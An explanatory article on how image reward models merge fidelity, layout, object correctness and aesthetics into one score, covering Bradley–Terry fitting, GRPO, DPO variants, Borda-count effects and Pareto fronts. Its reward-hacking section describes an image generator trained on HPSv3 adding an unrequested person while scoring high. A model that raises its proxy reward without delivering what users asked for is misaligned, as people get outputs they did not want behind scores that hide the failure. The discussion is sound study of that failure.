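# How reward models compress many dimensions of quality into one score

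## What a reward model's single score is and how it is used

A reward model is a neural network that scores the output of another AI system. It takes a request and an output, such as a question and an answer or a description and a picture, and returns one number. Developers train it on human judgments so that its score can stand in for a person's opinion while the other system is being trained, when people could not review every output. The approach spread with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits with making the release of ChatGPT a success.

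People judge an output on several qualities at once, and a reward model's single score has to cover them all. In *AutoRubric-T2I*, which proposes written criteria in place of a learned score, Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator for 500 steps to raise its score from HPSv3, a reward model for images. In one example, the prompt asked for a conical chef hat hidden behind a spherical snowball. The trained generator added a person the prompt didn't mention, and the picture still got a high HPSv3 score.

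Kao and colleagues list four dimensions of quality that such a score has to squeeze together, and the hat shows what each one means:

- Semantic fidelity is whether the picture as a whole depicts what the prompt means. A portrait with a hat in it is a picture of something else.
- Object correctness is whether the parts are right: a hat that is conical, a snowball that is spherical, the right number of each.
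- Spatial layout is whether the parts stand where they should, here with the snowball in front and the hat behind it.
- Perceptual quality is how good the picture looks: light, contrast, sharpness, no smears or melted edges.

The boundaries between these criteria are loose. A hat in the wrong place is arguably a failure of meaning too, and other teams use different criteria. *Z-Reward* (Jin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) has annotators score text-image alignment, realism, aesthetics and physical plausibility. But on any of these lists, a picture can do well on one criterion and badly on another. When Kao and colleagues scored the picture from the HPSv3-trained model on each criterion, it did well on surface quality and failed on prompt details and structure.

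### From votes to a number

A reward model learns from pairwise preferences, which record which of two outputs for the same prompt a person chose. The network usually starts as a model that already relates pictures to text. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) starts with Qwen2-VL, an open vision-language model, and adds a small network at the end that reduces its internal features of the prompt and picture to a score.

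Votes are choices and scores are numbers, so training needs a formula that connects the two. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(a ≻ b | x) = σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, a and b are the two outputs, and a ≻ b means a person picks a over b. The reward model's score for output a is r(x, a). The sigmoid function σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two scores are equal, the formula gives each output a 50% chance of being picked. The higher-scoring output's chance rises to 73% with a lead of one point, 88% with two points, and 95% with three.

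Fitting the model means choosing scores that make the recorded votes likely. The training loss is

L(θ) = − E[ log σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) ) ]

where a is now the output the person chose, b is the one they rejected, θ stands for all the adjustable parameters inside r, and E is the average over every vote in the dataset. A vote that the model gets right by two points adds about 0.13 to the loss before averaging. A vote that it gets wrong by two points adds about 2.13. Training adjusts θ to bring the average down, which mostly means pulling chosen outputs up and rejected ones down wherever the order is wrong or the margin thin.

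Both formulas use only the difference between two scores. Adding five to every score changes nothing, so the scores have no natural zero. In Ma and colleagues' comparison of image generators, average HPSv3 scores run from −0.24 for the old Stable Diffusion 2.0 to 10.55 for the newer Kolors. Kolors is far ahead, but its 10.55 is not out of a fixed maximum. The formulas also don't include the voter's reason, so a vote for the better-lit picture has the same effect on the loss as a vote for the picture with the hat in the right place.

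One variant, HPSv3, predicts a mean and a spread for each picture instead of a single score. When comparing two pictures, it averages the Bradley–Terry probability over both spreads to reduce the effect of noisy votes. This raised accuracy on Ma and colleagues' own test set slightly, from 76.3% to 76.9%. The spread describes how uncertain the overall score is, but it does not recover the separate dimensions of quality.

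### The image reward models that recur in the research

Three of the standard models date from 2023 and are now mostly of historical interest as predictors of taste. Xu, Liu and colleagues trained ImageReward on 137,000 expert comparisons and present it as the first general-purpose reward model for text-to-image generation (*ImageReward*, 2023). Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues trained PickScore on more than half a million votes by users of a public web app, who judged pictures made from their own prompts (*Pick-a-Pic*, 2023). Wu, Hao and colleagues trained HPSv2 on 798,000 choices by hired annotators (*Human Preference Score v2*, 2023).

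HPSv3 followed in 2025 with 1.17 million comparisons, adding images from newer generators and high-quality photographs. On its own test set, it picks the image people preferred 76.9% of the time, compared with 65.6% for PickScore, 65.3% for HPSv2 and 58.6% for ImageReward. HPSv3 has some advantage there because the test pairs come from the same collection as its training pairs. On ImageReward's test set, HPSv3 scores 66.8% and ImageReward 65.1%. *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation* (Wang, Zang and colleagues, 2025) presents UnifiedReward, a vision-language model that judges both images and video. It writes its verdict as text, either scoring one output or choosing between two.

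PickScore reached 70.5% on votes from its own web app. Guessing what a stranger will like is hard, and human "experts" (friends and colleagues of the researchers) reached only 68.0% on the same votes. PickScore was still in use in 2026, when Kao and colleagues trained a generator against it alongside HPSv3.

### What developers do with the score

The simplest use is ranking image generators by the average score of many pictures from each. Ma and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.94 between HPSv3's ordering of generators and the ordering by humans.

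Researchers also use these scores to filter training data. Wang and colleagues generate a batch of outputs for a prompt, then use UnifiedReward to compare them in pairs and sort them into winners and losers. They keep the highest-scoring winner and the lowest-scoring loser as a new preference pair, and train the generator on such pairs without human votes.

In best-of-n sampling, the generator produces n outputs for one prompt and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Xu and colleagues show examples of pictures selected from 64 using ImageReward. Kirstain and colleagues varied the random starting noise and the wording around the prompt, selected the picture with the highest PickScore, and asked people to compare it with the generator's ordinary output. People preferred the selected picture 71.4% of the time. Best-of-n is easy to apply because it doesn't change the generator,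 but it takes a lot of compute because, with 64 pictures, 63 are discarded.

Reinforcement learning pays the cost once, during training, by changing the generator so that high-scoring outputs become more common. In this setting the generator is called the policy. A popular method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for language models. Older methods train a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward to expect, and then check whether an output beat the prediction. GRPO drops the critic. It samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and compares each with the group's average:

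advantage of output i = (its score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose four pictures score 9, 10, 10 and 11. The mean is 10 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. The update makes the last picture more likely and the first less likely, and the middle two don't contribute to it. Because the advantages are calculated by dividing by the standard deviation, scores of 9.99, 10, 10 and 10.01 would give exactly the same advantages, so a tiny difference in score within a group can produce as large an update as a big one.

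*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to flow-matching models, the family of image generators that includes Stable Diffusion 3.5. These models turn random noise into a picture over a series of small steps, and each step is normally fully determined by the last. *Flow-GRPO* adds fresh noise at every step so that the policy can explore alternatives. It also includes a penalty (the KL term) that grows as the policy moves away from the original generator. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the many variants developed since.

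Kao and colleagues used Flow-GRPO for the chef-hat run, with groups of 24 pictures per prompt. Each picture gets a reward only once it is finished, and the same advantage then applies to every step that produced it. If pictures that contain a person score above their group's average, the update reinforces everything in them, including the person.

### Why training wants one number

Two pictures for the chef-hat prompt might each be better on a different dimension. The first correctly places the hat behind the snowball but has flat grey light, while the second is beautifully lit but has the hat in front. A ranking still has to put one above the other, and best-of-n has to keep one and discard the other. GRPO could compute a separate advantage for each dimension, but the layout advantage would push the policy towards the first picture and the lighting advantage would push it towards the second.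 The policy has one set of parameters and can take only one step at a time, so each update requires a judgement of which output is better overall.

Combining layout and light into one score requires an exchange rate between them. A developer can set that rate explicitly or leave it to the data. A reward model fitted to overall votes learns the rate from those votes without anyone seeing it.

Training at scale also requires scores that are fast, direct and differentiable, according to Jin and colleagues. Differentiable means that one can calculate how a small change in the picture would change the score. Xu and colleagues use this property to pass the gradient of the ImageReward score back into the generator without comparing samples. A short written critique may be a better judgment of the picture, but it has no gradient. The single score is a sensible engineering choice, and the objections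 to it concern what happens when training optimizes it heavily.

### Reward hacking and ordinary trade-offs

The score that training raises is a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for the quality people want. Reward hacking occurs when a model raises its proxy reward without improving that quality.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, and its toy example involves a proxy that leaves dimensions out. A robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each clean room at 1. Suppose the proxy counts only the attic. Cleaning just the attic then scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner, while cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen scores 0 and is worth 2. The paper calls this proxy hackable because it and the true reward rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders.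 Leaving something out does not always make a proxy hackable. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom and ignores only the kitchen, no such reversal can occur.

This standard is strict because the mere possibility of a reversal is enough to fail it. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) instead define hacking by the effect of optimisation, measured against the policy from before training. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on that policy's behaviour, which excludes rewards that were never sensible stand-ins. Hacking has occurred if optimising the proxy then drives the true reward below the starting policy's level, so merely mediocre results do not count. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) uses a broader definition that includes under-investment in unmeasured quality dimensions, even if nothing gets worse.

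A trade-off can look just like hacking if one watches only the individual dimensions, because in both cases one rises while another falls. They differ in whether the people whose judgment the proxy stands for would accept the exchange. Someone who asks for a mountain lake at sunset with a rowing boat may be happy with a much more beautiful picture that has no boat. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore often chose more attractive pictures than an older scorer did, sometimes at the expense of faithfulness to the prompt. To the extent that users really vote that way, PickScore measures their taste correctly.

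The chef-hat picture is harder to defend as a trade-off. The prompt contains two objects and one relation between them, and someone who types it presumably wants those and not an added person. But this is one picture, which the researchers chose to make a point, and their average results are mixed. On TIIF, a benchmark of instruction following, training on HPSv3 raised the generator's result on short prompts from 65.3% to 68.8%. On UniGenBench++, another benchmark of how well pictures match their prompts, it lowered the result from 61.0% to 58.8%. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, the second result points to hacking and the first does not, but neither benchmark measures people's overall judgment of the pictures. The HPSv3 score can't settle the question either, because it would rise with or without hacking.

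## How pairwise votes merge several dimensions into one score

An annotator who compares two pictures for the chef-hat prompt may weigh the position of the hat against the quality of the light, but the dataset records only the annotator's final choice.

Some teams ask annotators for more than a pairwise vote. According to *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026), ImageReward's annotators rated each picture for text match, fidelity and harmlessness before ranking the pictures by overall quality. For another dataset, annotators ranked pictures on text match and image quality together, with image quality taking precedence. A reward model fitted to those rankings will tend to put image quality first too, but someone who sees only its scores can't tell that the rankings followed this rule.

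### Implicit weights

A simple way to describe the merging is to treat the overall score as a weighted sum of dimension scores, as Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself*, do:

r(x, a) = w₁ r₁(x, a) + w₂ r₂(x, a) + … + w_D r_D(x, a)

Here rᵢ is the score on dimension i and wᵢ is how much that dimension counts. The Bradley–Terry formula then becomes

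P(a ≻ b | x) = σ( Σ wᵢ [ rᵢ(x, a) − rᵢ(x, b) ] )

Suppose fidelity has weight 1 and lighting has weight 0.5. A picture that leads by 2 on fidelity and trails by 3 on lighting has an overall lead of 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which gives it a 62% chance of winning. A picture that leads by 0.5 on fidelity and ties on lighting also has a 62% chance, so the votes alone can't distinguish the two cases.

Training finds the weights that best predict the votes in the dataset, without anyone setting them. The network doesn't store these weights as a list, and the relative importance it gives each dimension can differ between a portrait and a street map, so a weighted sum only approximates its score. Researchers can still estimate the average weights afterwards by regression.

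In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) examined which features of chatbot answers win votes in seven datasets. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the difference between two answers into a few recurring features, and had a language model name each feature. Then they measured how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning when both answers are the same length. On LMArena, a public site where users vote on chatbot answers, refusing a request lowers the win rate by 31 percentage points, while headings, lists and bold type raise it by 19. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, going along with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowers the win rate by 14 points. Developers often pool such datasets, and the weight on refusals then depends on how much of each dataset they include.

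Votes also can't give a dimension any weight unless it differs within some pairs. If both pictures in every pair contain the hat, the votes can't show how much a missing hat matters.

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) regressed a reward model's scores, instead of the votes, on features of the texts. It compared an open OpenAssistant model before and after training on HH-RLHF. Before training, a harmless text scored 0.85 points lower than a harmful one with otherwise equal features, and after training it scored 2.09 points higher. Eloquence was not a goal of the dataset, but it added 1.40 points before training and still added 0.81 after. The trained model also disagreed with 26% of the human votes, so its weights are not simply the voters' weights. Some of those votes may be noise, because on pairs where the model disagreed with the human vote both before and after training,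 GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human vote only 34% of the time.

Estimating a user's weights from votes is imprecise even when the dimensions are known. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) simulated five users with fixed weights on five dimensions and estimated those weights from a limited number of votes. For one user who put most of the weight on a few dimensions, the cosine similarity between true and estimated weights was 0.99, where 1 means the same proportions. For a user who weighted all five dimensions equally, it was 0.87, and the estimate put too much weight on one dimension.

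Weights learned from one kind of picture can also be nearly useless for another. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had ten professional designers compare AI-generated posters, logos, slides and similar work, both overall and on criteria such as typography, colour harmony and spatial accuracy. Nine existing judges, including PickScore and a version of HPSv2, each agreed with the designers' majority less than 55% of the time, barely better than chance. A small network trained on the designers' own votes reached 61%, while the estimated ceiling for a single rater was 74%. The study can't show how any one designer traded typography against colour, because each criterion had its own set of prompts.

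### Weight earned by correlation

A reward model can give weight to a dimension that voters ignore. Suppose voters choose by fidelity alone, and in 90% of pairs the more faithful picture is also the more attractive one, perhaps because better generators produce both. A reward model that can detect attractiveness but not fidelity would then give weight to attractiveness.

The best such a model can do is to give the more attractive picture a fixed lead of s points. Its average loss is

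L(s) = − 0.9 log σ(s) − 0.1 log σ(−s)

and the minimum lies where σ(s) = 0.9, so s = ln(0.9 / 0.1) = ln 9, or about 2.2. The model now predicts 90% of votes, well above HPSv3's 76.9%. Even its confidence is right on average. But it is wrong on every pair where fidelity and attractiveness conflict, and all its weight is on a dimension that the voters never considered.

Detecting fidelity imperfectly may not help the model. Suppose it also picks up a rough cue that points to the more faithful picture 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to attractiveness. The best fit gives this cue a weight of ln 4, or about 1.4, while the weight on attractiveness stays at 2.2. Attractiveness therefore outweighs the cue whenever the two disagree, and the model still gets every pair wrong where the more attractive picture is the less faithful one. The cue must be more than 90% reliable to outweigh attractiveness.

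More votes of the same kind would not change these weights, but more pairs in which the dimensions conflict would help. If half of all pairs were conflicts, attractiveness would no longer predict the votes and its weight would fall to zero. Movva and colleagues similarly note that the features they found in their regressions may not have caused people's choices, but that a model can learn them anyway.

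Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found something similar in text from language models of that time. They instructed the models to write either assertively or cautiously, then had one group of people rate overall quality and another rate assertiveness. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.68. That might only mean that better answers are more assertive, but crowdworkers also missed more factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was widest for assertive answers. Unlike the correct votes in the invented example, these votes are themselves skewed, and a reward model that fitted them perfectly would reproduce the skew.

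### Why rare faults count for little

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, worked out what Bradley–Terry fitting minimises when no score can match the votes exactly. Apart from constants, it is

E[ D_KL( p ‖ p̂ ) ]

where p is the share of votes that one output really gets against another, p̂ is the share the model predicts, and D_KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far apart the two are. The average counts each kind of pair as often as it appears in the dataset.

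Suppose one picture lacks an object from the prompt in 1% of pairs, and every voter rejects that picture. A model that can't detect the missing object, and sees the pictures as otherwise equal, predicts an even split. Its divergence on those pairs is ln 2, or 0.69, which adds only 0.007 to the average. It also loses only half a percentage point of accuracy. Now suppose lighting differs in half of all pairs and 70% of voters prefer the better-lit picture. Learning this mild preference lowers the average divergence by 0.041, about six times as much as learning to detect the missing objects.

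A reward model with unlimited data and capacity would learn a large penalty for the missing object, even if the flaw is rare. But a finite network trained on a limited number of votes may never learn that penalty, and the failure would hardly lower its overall accuracy.

Hosking and colleagues' data fit this. One group of crowdworkers marked ten types of error in 900 outputs, and another group rated the same outputs from 1 to 5. The researchers then predicted the ratings from the errors with lasso regression, which sets weak coefficients to zero. Six error types had some weight, and refusing to answer had the most. The other four had zero weight and were also the rarest, each occurring in under 1% of outputs. They included harmful content and bad grammar, which the researchers expected to matter in general.

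Factual errors also had a low weight, but apparently for a different reason: they take effort to check. Agreement between annotators was 0.94 for refusals and only 0.64 for factual errors.

### When annotators weigh the dimensions differently

Annotators often disagree about which qualities matter. In Zhu and colleagues' data, agreement between designers on overall rankings was about 0.19 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a vote but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is or which instructions they were following. They proved that with hidden context, standard fitting ranks outputs by a voting rule called Borda count, which here is an output's average win rate against the alternatives.

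Take three pictures for one prompt. A is the most faithful but the ugliest, B is fairly faithful and the best looking, and C is the least faithful, with looks in between. Of the annotators, 60% go by fidelity and rank A > B > C, and 40% go by looks and rank B > C > A. The shares of votes are:

| Picture | Against A | Against B | Against C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
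| C | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.4 |

A beats each of the others by 60 to 40, but B has the higher sum and therefore the higher average. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these shares puts B about 0.3 points above A, and C about 1.2 points below A. The fitted model predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, but B actually does so 40% of the time.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that the scores that minimize the loss rank outputs by their actual average win rates. At the minimum, slightly changing any one output's score doesn't reduce the loss, which is only possible if the output's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so it also means a higher actual average. The proof assumes that each output's score can be set independently and that the comparisons cover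 all pairs evenly.

B may well be the better choice, because nobody ranks it last, while 40% of annotators rank A last. Halpern and colleagues say Borda count favours broadly acceptable outputs, and the classic complaint is that this rewards blandness. A bigger problem is that nobody chose this rule, and incidental features of the data can change the winner. A beats B if C is not in the dataset, and A also comes first if developers replace each split vote with the majority's choice before fitting, as many do. If the fidelity voters dishonestly voted for C over B, B's sum would fall to 0.8 and A would win, so annotators can gain by misreporting. With other rankings, majorities could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

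The fitted score also doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, while a minority badly needs the information. Training on these users' votes teaches the chatbot to leave it out. No other way of fitting the same votes can fix this in general, because different average effects can produce the same votes. If half of users gain 3 from an answer and half lose 1, the average effect is +1. If half gain 1 and half lose 3, the average is −1, but the votes split evenly in both cases. The fitted order does match average benefit if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every output.

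Collecting more preference data from each annotator would help. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise votes can't identify hidden types of annotator and that rankings of three or more outputs are necessary. Halpern and colleagues cite work in which two comparisons per person are enough, under some assumptions about the structure of preferences.

Real reward models also can't set each output's score independently. The same parameters produce every score, so a change that improves the fit on common comparisons can worsen it on others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model can therefore score one output above another that every voter prefers. The proof doesn't show that such cases are common. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) mentions a newer result that reweighting the loss can make the model's rankings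 match unanimous preferences again.

### Predicting a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is distributional preference learning (DPL), in which the reward model predicts a range of scores for each output. One version predicts a mean m and a standard deviation s, and its predicted chance that a beats b is

P(a ≻ b) = Φ( ( m(a) − m(b) ) / √( s(a)² + s(b)² ) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. HPSv3 has the same two outputs, though its developers use them to handle noisy votes. The other version of DPL, called categorical, spreads probability over ten fixed score levels. A wide spread suggests that people judge the output by conflicting standards.

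The researchers tested this on HH-RLHF, where some annotators had voted for the more helpful answer and others for the less harmful one. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a small language model from 2023, as the reward model. They then collected 187 pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. They also tried a risk-averse version of each DPL model, which ranks answers by the bottom 1% of the predicted distribution instead of the mean.

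| Reward model | Votes used in training | Prefers the harmful answer | Picks the more helpful answer on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, risk-averse | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
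| Categorical, risk-averse | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a distribution alone made the results slightly worse, and the improvement came from the risk-averse ranking. The best version preferred the harmful answer in about 25 of the 187 pairs, compared with 47 for the standard model, but its helpfulness accuracy was two points lower. DPL also detected that the votes were mixed. In the mean-and-variance model, the share of score variation explained by the answers was 0.89 for helpfulness votes and 0.77 for harmlessness votes, but only 0.53 for both together.

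The experiment made the conflict sharper than it was in the original data, where it was mostly clear from the prompt which of two standards the annotators had used, and reward models learned to switch between them. To hide the standard, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the pairs by the opposite one. They didn't train a chatbot on the new scores, so it is unclear how well the method works under optimisation.

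DPL can detect that an answer is contested, but it can't identify which dimensions are in conflict. Risk-averse ranking then penalises every contested answer, which is sensible for instructions on committing crimes but less so for an unusual painting style. When developers know which standard each annotator used, they can train a separate model for each standard. DPL is meant for cases where nobody recorded that information.

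### The same merging without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the generator on the votes directly. It keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but replaces the learned score with an implicit one:

r(x, a) = β log( p_new(a | x) / p_old(a | x) ) + a term that depends only on x

Here p_new is the probability that the generator in training gives to output a, p_old is the probability that the original generator gives it, and β sets the scale. Training widens the gap between the winner's implicit score and the loser's, which generally makes the loser less likely. Each output still gets only one score. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that DPO therefore has the same problem with disagreeing voters, since it includes no theory of whose preferences count.

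Jang and colleagues argue that DPO makes an image generator unlearn the good features of pictures that lose the vote. Suppose a flatly lit picture with the hat beats a beautifully lit picture without it. DPO lowers the probability of the whole well-lit picture, including its lighting. On pairs where the human vote and an automatic aesthetic score disagreed, the implicit score of a DPO-trained generator was higher for the more aesthetic picture only 35% of the time. A model that had learned the human votes perfectly would score that picture lower on every such pair, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds.

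Their alternative, Multi Reward Conditional DPO (MCDPO), labels each pair with a win, loss or tie on every dimension and gives these labels to the generator as extra text. Training favours the picture with the hat when the label is "fidelity win, lighting lose", and the well-lit one when it is "fidelity lose, lighting win". The generator can therefore learn about lighting from a picture that lost the overall vote. To produce a new picture, the user requests a win on every dimension, and sampling steers away from what the generator would make for a loss.

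Easy dimensions can still crowd out hard ones during training, so the researchers randomly set some labels to a tie. Without this step, the generator's aesthetic results improved further, but its prompt-matching results collapsed.

They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, on about 180,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic v2, or 18% of the dataset. The labels came from the human vote and four automatic scorers: an aesthetic predictor, CLIP (which measures how well a picture matches its text), HPSv2 and PickScore. The table gives the share of prompts on which each trained generator beat the original. Every row uses the same amount of training data. A pair is "conflicting" when each image wins on at least one dimension.

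| Training | Aesthetic predictor | CLIP | Average of six scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, random pairs | 62.6% | 60.4% | 66.7% |
| DPO, conflicting pairs only | 57.0% | 56.4% | 59.0% |
| DPO, no conflicting pairs | 84.1% | 62.8% | 78.7% |
| MCDPO, random pairs | 91.8% | 57.6% | 81.1% |
| MCDPO, conflicting pairs only | 83.2% | 56.0% | 77.0% |

The results on conflicting pairs support the argument. Training on them alone with MCDPO worked better than training on random pairs with DPO, even though no example was labelled as a win on every dimension. But most of the gain doesn't require MCDPO. Leaving out conflicting pairs raised DPO's average by 12 points, and MCDPO added 2.4 more. Filtered DPO also matched prompts better than MCDPO, which did worse on this than ordinary DPO. Jang and colleagues raised MCDPO's CLIP result to 59.6% by requesting a tie on aesthetics for the first half of the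 generation steps, when the layout forms, and a win for the second half.

Four of the six scorers had also supplied training labels, which biases the comparison in MCDPO's favor, but it still did well on the other two. On ImageReward, MCDPO beat the original generator on 82.9% of prompts, compared with 62.6% for DPO. On MPS, a scorer whose makers collected separate votes for each dimension, MCDPO won on 76.7% and DPO on 68.1%. When people ranked the output of five generators on 100 prompts, MCDPO came first 46.5% of the time and the runner-up 13.1%.

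The method needs a good label for each dimension, and these labels are questionable. HPSv2 and PickScore are reward models fitted to overall votes, so two of the five "dimensions" already combine several qualities. The aesthetic predictor had a correlation of 0.01 with the human votes in the training data. Jang and colleagues take this as evidence that aesthetics and human preference conflict, but the predictor doesn't use the prompt and may be a poor measure of what those voters found attractive.

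## What a single score can and cannot represent

A single score can rank outputs that differ on several dimensions, as long as the preferences behind the ranking are consistent. If the score is a weighted sum, it can't express some goals, but this matters much less for averages over many outputs than for each output by itself. Whatever formula produces the score, developers can't change the weights once it has merged the dimensions. People who object to scalar rewards often confuse these two limits with being unable to rank outputs at all.

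### Any consistent ranking fits in one number

Suppose someone ranks 64 pictures for one prompt from best to worst, using as many dimensions as they like. If each picture's score is the number of pictures ranked below it, the scores run from 63 to 0 and reproduce the ranking exactly. This works for any finite set of outputs, provided the ranking is complete (every pair is either ordered or tied) and transitive (if a ranks at least as high as b, and b at least as high as c, then a ranks at least as high as c).

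A single score can represent even strict priorities. If fidelity comes first and lighting only breaks ties, and both get whole marks from 0 to 10, the score 11 × fidelity + lighting gives the right order, because ten marks for lighting can't make up for one mark of fidelity. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) say that no scalar can represent this kind of ordering, called lexicographic. They are right if the marks vary continuously. Each level of fidelity would then need its own stretch of the number line to hold all the levels of lighting, and there are more levels of fidelity than there are non-overlapping stretches. But a computer stores only finitely many levels, so a suitable score for individual outputs always exists, although the weight on fidelity may have to be very large.

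### Votes that form a cycle

Transitivity can fail when people compare outputs dimension by dimension. Here are three pictures with marks from 1 to 3:

| Picture | Fidelity | Layout | Lighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Suppose three pictures rank A, B, C from best to worst on one dimension, B, C, A on a second, and C, A, B on a third. An annotator who picks whichever picture is better on most dimensions will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. No single score can reproduce these choices, because it would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). The same cycle appears in the majority vote if each annotator consistently judges by one dimension and a third of the annotators use each. Each picture then wins one matchup by 67% to 33% and loses the other by the same margin.

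Bradley–Terry fitting gives all three pictures the same score because their average win rates (the Borda count) are equal, so it predicts an even split for every pair. Ranking the pictures helps little, because any ranking gets at least one matchup backwards and so predicts at most 56% of the votes correctly. A model that could treat each pair separately would predict 67% correctly.

General preference models do treat each pair separately. They drop the assumption that an output has a score of its own, and predict

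P(a ≻ b | x) = σ( s(x, a, b) ), with s(x, b, a) = − s(x, a, b)

Bradley–Terry is the special case where s is the difference between two scores. One way to build a more general s is to give every output two numbers, u and v:

s(x, a, b) = u_a v_b − v_a u_b

If u and v are coordinates and the three pictures are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, s is 0.87 for A against B, B against C, and C against A. Each picture then beats the next one 70% of the time. More coordinates allow more complicated patterns.

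When preferences among pictures A, B and C form a cycle, no picture is best, so training needs another target. A common choice is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that such a policy exists if policies can randomise. Here, that policy produces each picture a third of the time.

Scoring pairs accounts for cycles, but it still compresses the dimensions into one number per pair, which doesn't show which dimension decided the preference. It can also take more computation. A network that has to read both pictures together needs 2,016 comparisons to cover 64 samples, where an ordinary reward model needs 64 scores. The version with u and v avoids this because it computes the coordinates once per picture. Scoring pairs helps only to the extent that the votes really are cyclic, and a handful of noisy votes can form a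 cycle by chance.

### Where a weighted sum fails

Now take three pictures for the chef-hat prompt, scored from 0 to 1 on two dimensions:

| Picture | Fidelity | Lighting | Equal-weight sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct but grey | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Well lit, no hat | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Balanced | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

If these are the only pictures available, all three are on the Pareto front, because moving from any of them to another improves one dimension and worsens the other. If fidelity has weight w and lighting has weight 1 − w, the weighted sums are w, 1 − w and 0.4. Since w and 1 − w add to 1, the larger is at least 0.5, so no non-negative weights put the balanced picture first. Scoring each picture by its worse dimension does put the balanced picture first.

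But the minimum is also a single number, so the problem is the weighted sum rather than the use of one score. A weighted sum treats all points along a straight line as equally good, and the balanced picture lies below the line that joins the other two. At (0.6, 0.6) it would lie above that line, and any w between 0.4 and 0.6 would rank it first. Vamplew and colleagues make the same point about Pareto fronts that bend inwards, where the hollow contains good compromises that no linear weighting favours. Many other formulas do favour them. For example, adding the square roots of the two scores gives the balanced picture 1.26 and the others 1.

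A learned reward model can combine dimensions in ways that a weighted sum can't. For example, if annotators judged every picture by its weakest dimension, their preferences would be transitive, and a large enough network with enough votes could learn to do the same. The limits of a weighted sum apply most directly to developers who score the dimensions separately and then add them up. This is awkward because separate scores are the usual remedy for a single score that is hard to interpret.

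### Averages over many outputs

A policy can produce the grey picture half the time and the hatless picture the other half. Its scores then average (0.5, 0.5), which beats the balanced picture's (0.4, 0.4) on both dimensions. Measured by averages, the balanced picture isn't on the Pareto front, so the weighted sum correctly excluded it.

This holds generally, because a policy that chooses at random between two others can attain any average on the line between their results. The attainable averages therefore form a convex set. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) shows that in a multi-step decision problem the front lies on the boundary of a convex polytope, a flat-sided solid. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows that if policies may be stochastic, maximising weighted sums over all possible weights finds every Pareto-optimal policy. Applying a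 curved scoring rule to the averages doesn't reach anything new either. According to *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026), a rule that always rewards improvement on any of K objectives has its optimum at a mixture of at most K deterministic policies, all of them Pareto-optimal. The answer depends on which policies are allowed, so *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) treats each class of policy separately, both for weighted sums and for the worst case.

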